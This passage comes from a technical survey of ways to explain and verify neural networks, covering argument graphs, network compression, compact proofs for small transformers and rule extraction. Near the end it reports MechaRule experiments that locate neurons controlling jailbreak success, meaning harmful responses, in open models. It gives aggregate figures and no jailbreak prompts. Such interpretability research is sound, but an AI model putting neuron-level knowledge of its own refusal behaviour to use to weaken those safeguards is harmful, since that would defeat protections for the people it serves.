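Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, take the other approach and use training examples as the arguments. They object that the usual translation leaves hidden neurons in the graph without connecting them to meaningful concepts. In their method, each past case is an argument for its own label. It supports cases with the same label and attacks those with a different one. A new case attacks the past cases that are irrelevant to it. Each class has a target argument, and the model predicts the class whose target argument ends up strongest.

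This method also uses the substitute inverse for ReLU, but this does no harm because the method's starting strengths are never negative. *Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) describes a successor that adds the starting strength directly. The successor also groups the training data and keeps only a few representative cases, so the graph stays small enough to train and read.

Gould and Toni compared the newer method with ordinary networks on nine datasets, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, averaged over the classes. The newer method scored higher on four datasets, including all three image datasets, and came within 1.3 points of the ordinary networks on four others. On the ninth, a chess dataset, it scored 75.9%, compared with 82.4% for the ordinary network.

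In one example, the model classifies a photograph as a ship. The graph marks all but one of the truck photographs as irrelevant to the new image, while it marks only one of the ship photographs as irrelevant, one taken from above. Anyone can look at these photographs and judge whether the comparison is sensible, which is impossible with an unlabelled neuron.

But neural networks still calculate how strong each case is and how strongly it attacks the others. The graph shows that the new image ruled out a truck, but the reason depends on features with no more stated meaning than the hidden units they replaced. The method also requires training a new model, so it can't explain a network that is already in use, such as the lender's.

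## What does an argument graph guarantee once it is small enough to read?

An exact argument graph is as large as the network it represents, so people can rarely read it. Sparsification makes the graph smaller by merging or removing parts, but the smaller graph no longer computes the same function as the network. Its guarantees about the network then depend on how far the two functions can differ.

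### Merging neurons that behave alike

SpArX, the method of Ayoobi and colleagues, shrinks the network first and translates it afterwards.

1. Run the network on a dataset and record the activations (outputs) of every hidden neuron.
2. Choose how many clusters each hidden layer should have, and group neurons with similar activations using K-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Replace each cluster with a single neuron. Average the biases and incoming weights of the original neurons, and add up their outgoing weights.
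4. Translate the smaller network into a QBAF.

Their first example is a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, trained to output 1 when exactly one input is 1. The hidden neurons have these activations:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.7 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

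The distance between two neurons is the square root of their summed squared differences over the dataset. Neurons 1 and 3 are 0.1 apart and neurons 2 and 4 are 0.8 apart, while neurons 1 and 2 are 2.9 apart. SpArX therefore pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 when it forms two clusters. In the resulting graph, one hidden argument supports the output when only the second input is on, and the other supports it when only the first is on, so a reader can see the rule the network learned.

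The merge is exact for identical neurons. If two copies of a neuron each support the output with weight 3, a single copy with weight 6 has the same effect. For neurons that only behave alike, Ayoobi and colleagues describe the merge as a heuristic. They minimise the differences in weights and biases because minimising the differences in activations has no simple solution.

SpArX can also build a graph for a single input. It samples nearby inputs and gives the closest ones the most weight, as LIME does. It then rescales the connections so that each merged neuron passes on roughly what its original neurons passed on near that input. The published formula divides by the merged neuron's activation, so it is undefined when that activation is zero.

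### What SpArX measures

Ayoobi and colleagues define two measures of error. Input-output unfaithfulness is the squared difference between the outputs of the original and merged networks, summed over the output neurons and the dataset. Structural unfaithfulness compares each original neuron's activation with that of the merged neuron that replaced it:

Σₓ Σₙ (aₙ(x) − a_C(n)(x))²

In this formula, x runs over the dataset, n over the hidden and output neurons, aₙ is the activation of neuron n, and C(n) is the merged neuron that stands for it. A merged network with the right outputs can still score badly on this measure if its hidden neurons behave differently from the originals. When the explanation is for a single input, both measures give more weight to samples near that input.

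The main experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on three datasets: iris flowers, breast cancer, and COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, including whether they reoffended within two years. The comparison method was HAP, which compresses a network by removing the parameters to which it is least sensitive. The table shows unfaithfulness after 80% compression.

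| Dataset | Input-output, HAP | Input-output, SpArX | Structural, HAP | Structural, SpArX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.28 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| Breast cancer | 1.00 | 0.21 | 116.20 | 2.34 |
| COMPAS | 0.26 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 0.05 |

The results show that grouping neurons by their activations preserves much more of the original computation than ordinary pruning does. HAP isn't designed to preserve the behaviour of individual neurons, and Ayoobi and colleagues say the results do not make SpArX a better compression method in general.

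For explanations of single inputs in a breast cancer dataset, SpArX at 80% compression had an input-output unfaithfulness of 0.0156, compared with 0.1623 for LIME. On a larger dataset about forest cover, across 15 networks with up to five hidden layers of 500 neurons, SpArX never scored above 0.0064 and LIME never scored below 0.2375.

These scores don't measure readability. For the largest forest network, LIME's explanation of a class is a linear formula with at most 54 coefficients, one per input. The SpArX graph still has 500 hidden arguments and 46,100 attacks and supports. A graph that large ought to imitate the network better than a linear formula does, but nobody could read it.

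The graph that Ayoobi and colleagues interpret comes from a much smaller COMPAS network, with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. At 85% compression, it has three hidden arguments, one attacking the prediction of reoffending and two supporting it. The merged network gave the same class as the original in 94.6% of cases, compared with 98.3% at 20% compression. To make the graph legible, they also left out connections with low weights, so the 94.6% figure describes a network with more connections than the graph shows.

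The evidence for this reading of the graph is a check against the data. For example, one supporting argument depends only on whether the person has a violent reoffence on record, and everyone in the data with that feature did reoffend. This shows that the reading is true of the defendants, but not that the network computes its prediction this way. The perfect match also suggests that the feature comes close to recording the outcome being predicted.

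### A perfect score and a reversed decision

The lender's network shows how a merge can go wrong. Its first hidden unit has weights of 1, 1 and 0 and a bias of −1, and its second has weights of −1, 0 and 1 and no bias. Averaging these gives weights of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 and a bias of −0.5. The outgoing weights, 2 and −1, add up to 1. The merged network is therefore

y = ReLU(0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3 − 0.5)

Income has disappeared from the merged network because the two original units used it in opposite directions. The strongest possible applicant, at (1, 1, 0), scores 2 in the original network and 0 in the merged one, so an approval becomes a refusal. The amount requested now supports approval, although it could only count against approval in the original.

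The merged network approves only applicants whose repayment record and request are both exactly 1. Its fidelity on evenly spread applicants is still about 74%, the same as that of the rule "refuse everyone".

On evenly spread applicants, these units' activations typically differ by about 0.39, so SpArX would merge them only if the user allowed too few clusters. But the difference can disappear on a narrower dataset. Suppose the analyst uses only applicants from one branch, where income and repayment record never add up to more than 1 and nobody requests more than their income. Both hidden units are then off for every applicant, so the distance between them is 0 and SpArX treats them as identical.

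The merged unit is off for all these applicants too, because x2 + x3 can't exceed x2 + x1, which is at most 1. Both measures of unfaithfulness are therefore 0. The merged network matches the original exactly on the analyst's data but still reverses the decision at (1, 1, 0).

Like a fidelity score, each measure is computed only on a dataset, and Ayoobi and colleagues do not prove a bound on the error over a region of inputs. A low structural score is still better evidence of faithfulness than a low input-output score alone, because more of the computation had to match.

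### Compressing one layer at a time

SpArX groups the neurons in every layer by their activations in the original network. But merging the first layer slightly changes the inputs to the second, and the errors can build up. Kim and Lee address this by compressing the layers in order. After merging a layer, they run the data through the merged version and use the new activations to group the neurons in the next layer.

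Kim and Lee tested this on the breast cancer data with networks of 5, 10 and 20 hidden layers, again at 80% compression. For 20 layers of 100 neurons, input-output unfaithfulness fell by about 21%, from 0.0131 to 0.0104. They report 26% because they divide by the new value instead of the old one. They make the same mistake in their results for single inputs, where they report a fall of 44% as 79%. Structural unfaithfulness for the 20-layer network fell by 6%, from 0.4342 to 0.4084.

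The largest gain was for the network with 10 layers of 100 neurons, where input-output unfaithfulness dropped from 0.0337 to 0.0137. Many other gains were small, and on single inputs the structural score for the 20-layer network got slightly worse. Kim and Lee also found that errors rose sharply at particular layers, which they attribute partly to neurons that are almost always off. The lender's two units looked identical because they too were almost always off.

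The paper doesn't include an argument graph from any of these networks. At 80% compression, the 20-layer network still has 400 hidden arguments and more than 8,000 connections. Both papers measure a graph's complexity by multiplying together the number of clusters in each hidden layer, which gives the number of routes a reader might have to trace from an input to an output. For this network, the result is 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶.

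### Do explanations of the graph survive the merge?

Even a small graph can be hard to take in, so researchers often attach scores to its parts. *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks* (Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SpArX preserves two kinds of score. The first is given to each argument and measures how sensitive the conclusion is to that argument's starting strength. The second is given to each attack or support and measures its average effect on the conclusion across different combinations of the other attacks and supports, which is the idea behind SHAP.

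To compare the graphs, they checked each merged neuron's score against the average score of the original neurons in its cluster. They did the same for connections. The table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring items were still in the top ten after 20% and 80% sparsification.

| Dataset | Arguments, 20% | Arguments, 80% | Connections, 20% | Connections, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 57.7% | 72.6% | 27.5% | 38.6% |
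| Diabetes | 82.0% | 59.1% | 24.7% | 49.3% |
| Breast cancer | 77.8% | 60.4% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| COMPAS | 88.1% | 60.0% | 31.0% | 62.4% |

Sparsification preserved argument scores fairly well but not connection scores. This is a particular problem for argumentation, because the connections are the attacks and supports that distinguish an argument graph from a list of important neurons. The connection scores came from very small networks, with at most ten neurons per layer, because the calculation is slow. In some rows, overlap may rise with sparsification because a smaller graph has fewer connections to choose from.

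Peacock and colleagues also report that connections moved by about 30% in the rankings on average, yet the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of around 0.8. These figures are incompatible if the 30% is a share of the list's length, since an average shift that large limits the correlation to about 0.46. The percentage may have another definition that the paper doesn't give.

Peacock and colleagues also tested explanations that describe how the graph's weights would have to change for the conclusion to reach a chosen strength. They found such changes for the small graph and spread them over the original connections. The conclusion then reached the chosen strength in only 2% to 21% of cases, though it usually moved in the right direction.

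They suspect the weights should not have been spread equally. Another likely cause is that their formula doesn't reverse the merge. If two identical neurons each receive weight 1 from income, SpArX averages these weights, so the merged neuron also receives 1. The formula then divides that 1 between the two neurons, giving each 0.5 instead of the original 1.

The approximate answers could still speed up a search on the full network when used as its starting point. For COMPAS networks with at least 500 connections, starting from the answer for a graph with 90% sparsification cut the average running time by 87%. But for diabetes networks, starting from the answer for a graph with 20% sparsification tripled the average running time. Peacock and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees for all these explanations to future work.

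### A theorem about the graph may be false of the network

Argumentation has its own theorems, many of them about the functions that turn arguments' starting strengths into final ones. One widely studied property is dialectical monotonicity. As *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) defines it, adding or strengthening an attacker never makes an argument stronger, and adding or strengthening a supporter never makes it weaker, provided everything else stays the same.

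In a ReLU graph, strengthening an attacker never strengthens the argument it attacks, because a stronger attacker lowers the argument's weighted sum and ReLU never turns a lower sum into a higher output. In the lender's exact graph, for example, strengthening h2 can't strengthen "approve". This guarantee also holds for the network, because the graph computes exactly the same function.

The theorem also holds for the merged graph, where the amount requested affects approval only by supporting the merged argument, which supports approval. A larger request therefore never lowers the merged graph's score, but it can lower the score of the lender's network. At (0.9, 0.8, 0.5) the network's score is 1.4, and raising the request to 1 lowers it to 1.3.

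We need a bound on the difference between the small graph's scores and the network's to apply a theorem about the graph to the network. Suppose the scores differ by at most δ everywhere in a region. If the graph gives an applicant in that region at least 0.5 + δ, the network's score is at least 0.5, so it must approve. If a larger request never lowers the graph's score in the region, it may still lower the network's score there, but by at most 2δ.

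For the lender's merged network, the smallest possible δ over the whole cube is 2, which the applicant at (1, 1, 0) attains. The merged score never exceeds 0.5, so the bound can't prove any approval. Deleting h2 instead would have given a smaller error, at most 1.

A verifier could compute such bounds. The siamese encoding, which researchers have used to compare a circuit with its full network, would work equally well with a merged network in place of the circuit. The verifier could also bound the difference between each neuron and its replacement, which would replace structural unfaithfulness, an average over a dataset, with a guarantee over a region. Ayoobi and colleagues, Kim and Lee, and Peacock and colleagues rely on measurements instead. The breast cancer network in the SpArX experiments has 100 hidden neurons, and verifiers already handle networks of that size over small regions.

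Neurons can also be merged in a way that automatically gives lower and upper bounds on the output. Ayoobi and colleagues mention an earlier method that does this, Prabhakar and Afzal's interval neural networks, which group neurons by their parameters. For the lender, such a merge would keep a range for each weight that covers both units' values.

- The incoming weights become [−1, 1] for income, [0, 1] for repayment record and [0, 1] for the amount requested. The bias becomes [−1, 0].
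- At (1, 1, 0), the merged unit receives a sum between −2 and 2, so its output lies in [0, 2].
- Each outgoing weight lies in [−1, 2], and there are two of them, so the total lies in [−2, 4].
- The score therefore lies in [−4, 8].

The true score of 2 is inside this range, as it must be, but the range is too wide to determine the decision. Merging only units that are closer together would give tighter bounds but a larger graph.

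Some theorems also cover graphs that change over time. In *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026) study debates in which people add or alter arguments step by step. An argument is safe if its strength meets a chosen threshold at every step, and live if it meets the threshold at the last one. Every safe argument is therefore live, but a live argument may have fallen below the threshold earlier. They prove that the two properties are equivalent if each step only adds arguments that have no effect on the existing ones.

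Sparsification gives no such protection, because it changes the arguments that lead to the conclusion. If we treat the lender's exact graph and merged graph as two steps, with a threshold of 0.5, "approve" falls from 2 to 0 for the applicant at (1, 1, 0) and is neither safe nor live. Ganguly and colleagues explain that these properties are hard to guarantee in general, even for debates that people write.

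### Rules as arguments

Luca Longo and colleagues build argument graphs from rules extracted from a model rather than from its neurons. Each rule is an argument, and conflicting rules attack each other. Unlike most hidden neurons, these arguments have premises that people can read and dispute.

The analyst's original rule about the lender is "if income is at least 0.6 and repayment record at least 0.7, approve". A second rule is "if income is at most 0.62, repayment record at most 0.75 and the request at least 0.9, refuse". Both cover the applicant at (0.6, 0.7, 1), so they attack each other, and the graph needs a way to determine which one wins.

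If the rule with broader coverage wins, the graph approves this applicant, because the first rule covers 12% of all possible applicants and the second covers less than 5%. If the more specific rule wins, the graph refuses the applicant, as the network does. Both policies are coherent, but the graph does not determine which one matches the network. It does show which policy was chosen, whereas ECLAIRE's vote among rules does not show why one rule should beat another.

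A verifier can determine which rule is false of the network. Here, no applicant who meets the second rule's conditions can score above 0.46, so that rule is sound and the first is not. The argument graph can suppress a false rule where another rule attacks it, but the false rule still applies elsewhere. At (0.63, 0.7, 1), for example, only the first rule applies, so the graph approves the applicant without any conflict, but the network refuses.

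### A debate about an image classifier

Kori and colleagues explain an image classifier's decision as a debate between two trained programs, which they call agents. One argues for the classifier's chosen class and the other for its second choice.

The method first trains a codebook for each class (a list of typical visual features) and a surrogate that predicts the class from these features. Agents then take turns presenting a feature of the image. Each agent uses its own small classifier to calculate its confidence from the features presented so far. The debate ends when the agents agree or new features add little to the earlier ones.

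The same feature can count as an attack for one agent and a support for the other. In the paper's example, one person sees pineapple on a pizza as a reason to avoid a restaurant, while the other sees it as a reason to go.

Kori and colleagues prove that their debates are dialectically monotonic, but the proof follows almost directly from how they label the features. An agent records a feature as an attack if it lowered the agent's confidence and as a support if it didn't. Attacks therefore can't raise confidence, whatever the agent has learned. The theorem is about the agents' own classifiers, which are linked to the image classifier only through training.

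The evidence for that link comes from experiments on photographs of human and animal faces, using two standard classifier designs. For classifiers trained on correct labels, the surrogate's prediction from the features in the debate matched the classifier's prediction on 96% to 99% of test images. The best of the heat-map and feature-score methods reached 74% on an adapted version of the same test.

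In the same study, a classifier for human faces trained on partly wrong labels was right on 61% of test images. The surrogate, given the codebook features of the same images, was right on 91%. If both figures are measured against the same correct labels, the two must have disagreed on at least 30% of the images. Yet when the surrogate used the features from the debates, it matched the classifier every time. Agreement after a debate therefore doesn't show that the surrogate works like the classifier in general.

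With correctly trained classifiers, the two debating agents reached the same conclusion in only 24% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset and the design.

### Models that decide by argumentation

The mismatch disappears if the argument graph itself computes the decision. ProtoArgNet and Deep Arguing both classify this way, so their graphs don't have to approximate another model.

*ProtoArgNet* (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2025) describes an image classifier in which a large convolutional network turns the image into a 7 × 7 grid of features. The model compares each grid position with 1,024 learned prototypes, each corresponding to a patch of a training image, such as a bird's beak. It keeps each prototype's best match and allows at most one prototype per position. A small network then combines these matches into a score for each class, and SpArX turns that small network into an argument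 graph.

In one example, the researchers coloured the tail of a Baird's sparrow black. The model still recognised the species, and in the explanation the head supported the decision while the tail attacked it. Explanations used about 25 prototypes per bird photograph and 8 per car, and could never use more than 49, one for each position in the grid.

ProtoArgNet was also more accurate than eight earlier prototype models. It classified 85.4% of bird photographs correctly, compared with 83.6% for the best of the others. On an artificial task that depended on the relative positions of shapes, it scored 99.8%, while the others scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

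A user can inspect only the last stage. They can see that a patch "looks like" a prototype, but the large network computes that similarity and may use different features than a person would. Shrinking the graph also brings back the mismatch. The model's accuracy didn't change when SpArX merged 400 hidden parts into 80, and it fell by at most half a point with 24. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the smaller graph makes the same decisions, since two models with the same accuracy can misclassify different images.

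ProtoArgNet's activation function, GELU, also undermines monotonicity. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU that dips below zero for negative inputs. When its input rises from −2 to −0.75, its output falls from about −0.05 to −0.17. Strengthening a supporter can therefore weaken an argument, which dialectical monotonicity rules out. GELU also has no inverse, so the biases need the same repair as with ReLU.

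In Deep Arguing, the case-based method of Gould and Toni, neural networks compute how exceptional each training case is relative to every other, and more exceptional cases attack or support less exceptional ones. How the method compares cases matters because argument strengths may never settle if the graph has cycles. The method takes the difference between two cases on each learned feature, squashes it to a number between −1 and 1, and averages the results. It creates a connection only if the average is positive, so two cases can't attack each other.

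This guarantee rules out cycles between two cases but not longer ones. Suppose three cases have the learned features (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). The first is larger than the second on two of the three features, as is the second compared with the third, and the third compared with the first. After the differences are squashed, the two small advantages outweigh the one large disadvantage, so every comparison is positive and the connections form a cycle. A further condition weakens a connection if a third case lies between the two in exceptionality, but none does here. Gould and Toni penalise cycles during training, which makes them less likely but doesn't rule them out.

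When the strengths settle, the graph describes the final step exactly, and a user can check the calculation by hand. Neural networks make the comparisons that produced the connections, so proving anything about those comparisons still requires a verifier.

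## How far do the guarantees reach for large language models?

Large language models are transformers, and researchers have so far proved explanations only of very small transformers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Like the lender's network, a transformer usually has feedforward layers, but it also has attention heads. At each position, a head compares the current token with the tokens up to that point, assigns each a weight, and passes on a weighted average of information about them.

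*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that two formal approaches, compact proofs and provable circuits, still work only on small models. Researchers who study larger models have either replaced parts of the proof with measurements or proved something other than how the model works.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feedforward layers, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by testing it on all of them, without any explanation of how the model works. The average accuracy was 99.92%. This method is impractical for ordinary text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens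 allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

The researchers then worked out how the models find the largest number. The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so for the input (47, 48, 49, 50) the head puts about 71% of its attention on 50.

This structure allows a shorter proof that checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, with the input (50, 20, 30, 10) and any given wrong answer, if we ignore the small effects of position, the wrong answer outscores the right one exactly when a sum with one term for each input number is positive. If the term for 30 is at least as large as the term for 20, replacing 20 with 30 can't lower the sum. So if the model is right about (50, 30, 30, 10), it is also right about (50, 20, 30, 10). If the term for 20 is larger, the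 same argument works with (50, 20, 20, 10). The proof therefore checks both simpler inputs, and it covers position by assuming the least favourable order.

An even shorter proof makes more use of the explanation. Numbers far below the largest one get almost no attention, so the proof groups them and assumes the input contains whichever of them would do the most harm. Each case it certifies is in effect a sound rule, such as "if the largest number is 50, the last is 10 and the other two are at most 40, the model answers 50".

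| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also group the small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 67.5% | 4 million |
| Also simplify the last number's direct effect on the answer | 61.0% | 2 million |

The third proof separately bounds two quantities that share a variable, which makes the combined bound looser than it needs to be. This is called the dependency problem. Gross and colleagues reduce the error by moving most of the variable's effect into one of the quantities before bounding them. Without this step, the proved accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

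The last two proofs use more of the explanation but are no shorter than the third, because they still require multiplying out the matrices that copy numbers to the output. The researchers found no way to shorten that part.

A false explanation can weaken a bound but can't make it false, because the theorem behind each method holds for every possible set of weights. Gross and colleagues therefore propose grading an explanation by how high an accuracy bound it yields with a proof of a given length. The grade has to include length because running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding of the model.

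Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs promising partly for this reason. They describe two research teams whose explanations of the same model both seemed valid but contradicted each other. The model had learned a group operation, which combines two elements into a third, as addition does with numbers.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied compact proofs to 100 networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. One explanation led to a bound of nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% bound deviated from the explanation. A different explanation gave no useful bound for any of the 100. The proofs could therefore be used to distinguish networks that fit an explanation from those that didn't. These networks have only 14,400 possible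 inputs, though, so testing every input was also practical.

### Why small errors lead to useless bounds

Every explanation leaves out some of the network, and a proof has to allow for the largest error the omitted parts could cause. Suppose a model's score includes 1,000 unexplained terms, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the terms mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.3 in size. Without any information about the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 10 in size.

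Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one layer. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices together. One pattern in the combined matrix is about 620 times as strong as the next, so approximating the matrix by that pattern loses little. But calculating the combined matrix takes a lot of computing power for a large model. When they approximated each of the original matrices instead, the individual errors were small, but the bound had to allow for the worst way the errors could combine. That worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless.

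More layers make the problem worse. If each of 20 layers adds an error of at most e and can double the errors it receives, the final error can be as large as (2²⁰ − 1)e, or about a million times e. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors cancel in a real network.

One alternative to a worst-case bound is a typical-case estimate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, presents a method that estimates the average output of a feedforward network from its weights, without running it on samples. But the method is for wide networks with random weights, which have not yet been trained and so have no learned behavior to explain.

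Transformers with feedforward layers are also harder to explain. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), earlier studies of small transformers that learned modular addition (adding on a clock face) treated the feedforward layer as a black box.

### Certificates for larger models

*BlockCert* (2025) applies certificates to TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters. It builds a surrogate for each block of layers and measures, on sample text, how far the surrogate's output differs from the original's. A theorem, checked in Lean, combines these errors into a bound for the whole model, but the errors may differ on other text. On a set of difficult prompts, the surrogate model's perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, was within 0.00006 of the original's.

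*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check circuits in a model about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its claims cover only a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and the solver found a counterexample outside the list. Its strongest result is about a model that the researchers built and adjusted for the purpose, not the original one. With so few prompts, running the model and the circuit on each one would also show whether they agree.

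### Theorems written by AI

AI systems can now write proofs about transformers. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, October 2026) presents theorems that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol discovered and proved. The researchers specified the problem and reviewed the results. The model found the main theorems in about nine and a half hours and later wrote Lean versions for a computer to check.

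The theorems give the number of attention heads that a one-layer transformer without feedforward layers needs to compute a yes-or-no function of n bits. The proof shows that each head contributes a ratio of two linear expressions to the final score, and that the denominator is always positive. With H heads, multiplying the score by all the denominators therefore gives a polynomial of degree at most H with the same sign as the score. The transformer thus needs at least as many heads as the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign matches the function's answer on every input.

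A function that depends only on how many of its n input bits are 1 needs as many heads as the number of times its answer changes as that count rises from 0 to n. Whether at least three bits are 1 changes once, so one head is enough. Parity, which is whether an odd number of bits are 1, changes at every step and needs n heads.

These theorems can prove some explanations false. If a researcher claims that one head in such a model computes the parity of five bits by itself, the claim is wrong whatever the model's weights are. But the theorems cover only one layer, and they describe what the architecture can compute rather than what a trained model computes.

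*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (November 2026) also used AI to produce Lean proofs. It confirms a theory of how very wide two-layer networks learn. The paper calls the size of these networks astronomical and the result's practical impact narrow. AI has made proofs easier to write, but neither result explains a trained language model.

### From a transformer to a weighted automaton

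Finite automata can describe some recurrent networks, and Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, try to extend this approach to transformers. A weighted automaton has a number on each transition between states. For a given text, it multiplies the numbers along each possible path and adds the products, so it outputs a number instead of a yes or no. Programs can compare and simplify such automata.

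The first step rewrites attention as a calculation that reads one token at a time. Suppose three tokens have attention weights of 1, 3 and 4 and carry the values 8, 4 and 2. The weighted average is (8 + 12 + 8) / 8 = 3.5. We can get the same answer by keeping only the total weight and the average so far:

- After the first token, the weight is 1 and the average is 8.
- After the second, the weight is 4 and the average is (1 × 8 + 3 × 4) / 4 = 5.
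- After the third, the weight is 8 and the average is (4 × 5 + 4 × 2) / 8 = 3.5.

Agarwal and colleagues then divide the result by the total weight again, which would give 0.4375. This last division appears to be a mistake, and removing it corrects the calculation.

A more serious problem is that the weights depend on the query, a list of numbers that the model computes from the last token in the text. The calculation needs the query from the start, before it reaches that token. In the one-layer model that Agarwal and colleagues define, we could fix this by running a separate copy of the calculation for each possible last token, about 50,000 in all. In a deeper transformer, the query in later layers also depends on the rest of the text, so we would need a copy for every possible text.

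The second step is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for that beginning followed by that ending. The table's rank is the smallest number of rows from which we can build all the others by scaling and adding. A 1961 theorem states that a weighted automaton can compute the model's output exactly for every text if and only if the rank is finite, and that the smallest such automaton has as many states as the rank.

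For example, a function that counts the missed payments in a customer's history has the rows (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) for beginnings and endings with zero, one or two missed payments. The third row is twice the second minus the first, and longer histories follow the same pattern. The rank is therefore 2, so two states are enough.

Suppose an attention head gives every month the same weight and computes the share of payments missed. If the beginning of a history contains only paid months and the ending starts with the only missed payment, the entry is 1 divided by the total number of months. However far we extend a table of such entries, each new row is linearly independent of the earlier ones. The rank is therefore infinite, so no weighted automaton matches this simple head on histories of every length.

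Agarwal and colleagues consider only texts up to a chosen length, where an automaton can match the model exactly or approximately. But even with a limit of two tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 2.5 billion beginnings and as many endings, so the table pairing them has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries and would take up 25 exabytes at four bytes each. The method also needs another table of the same size for each token in the vocabulary. They acknowledge that the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length limit, and that they haven't been able to run it on a real transformer.

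They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's output matches a given automaton. The test needs only samples of text, so it could apply to models with secret weights. The proof does not establish that the test works as it is meant to, accepting if the total difference between the two distributions is below ε and rejecting if it is above ε. For example, if the two differ by 0.9ε and all of the difference is in short texts, the test should accept, but its procedure for short texts is certain to accept only when the difference is below ε/3.

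### Rules tied to neurons by experiment

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) extracts rules from models with up to seven billion parameters, but relies on experiments instead of proof. Its method, MechaRule, looks for single neurons that control a behaviour and for rules that predict when each neuron matters. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a feedforward layer passes on to the rest of the model.

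1. Ask a language model to suggest conditions that might separate the model's successes from its failures, such as "the first number is divisible by 3". Learn rules from these conditions.
2. Use the rules to choose contrasting prompts, and use a fast approximate method to shortlist neurons.
3. Ablate a large group of neurons, which here means replacing their outputs with average values. If this changes few answers, discard the group. Otherwise, split it in half and test each half, until single neurons remain.
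4. For each neuron found, learn a rule that predicts which answers change when that neuron alone is ablated.

The tasks were arithmetic with numbers from 0 to 299, and jailbreaking, which means using a prompt to try to get a harmful response from the model. In the table, a "success" is a correct sum or a harmful response. A rule counts as accurate if it scores at least 0.70 on new cases, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A score of 0.70 means the rule is wrong 15% of the time if both outcomes are equally common and it errs equally often on each.

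| Task | Model | Success rate | Neurons found | With an accurate rule | Successes some neuron reverses | Failures some neuron reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-7B | 9.6% | 120 | 49 | 97.6% | 28.7% |
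| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-1.5B | 6.6% | 199 | 81 | 100% | 32.5% |
| Jailbreaking | GPT-J-6B | 2.7% | 945 | 28 | 100% | 17.3% |

High figures for reversed successes are easy to reach because of how they are counted. An answer counts as reversed if ablating any one of the neurons changes it, and the method looks for neurons that each change at least 20% of answers in some group. If 40 such neurons had independent effects, only about 0.01% of answwould stay the same under every ablation. The 100% for GPT-J's arithmetic also covers very few prompts, because the model answers only 2% of the arithmetic prompts correctly.

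The accurate rules are stronger evidence because the researchers tested them on held-out cases. But they found accurate rules for only 399 of the 1,749 neurons.

They also checked part of the search by ablating every shortlisted neuron separately. MechaRule found 129 of the 133 neurons that changed at least half the answers in some group, using about 2% as many ablations as this check. It found 66% of all the neurons that met the 20% threshold, including 766 of the 972 that turn successes into failures but only 25 of the 226 that do the opposite.

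These results are not a guarantee. The search tests each group of neurons on at most 64 prompts of each kind. Each decision to discard a group has its own confidence level, but the researchers don't control the chance of error across the whole search, because a version that did so discarded too few groups. Setting neurons to an average value may also put the model in a state that no real prompt produces. Sovrano and colleagues describe their main result as "evidence of necessity under ablation", and say it does not show that the neurons are sufficient, unique or minimal.

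### Letting an argument graph make the decision

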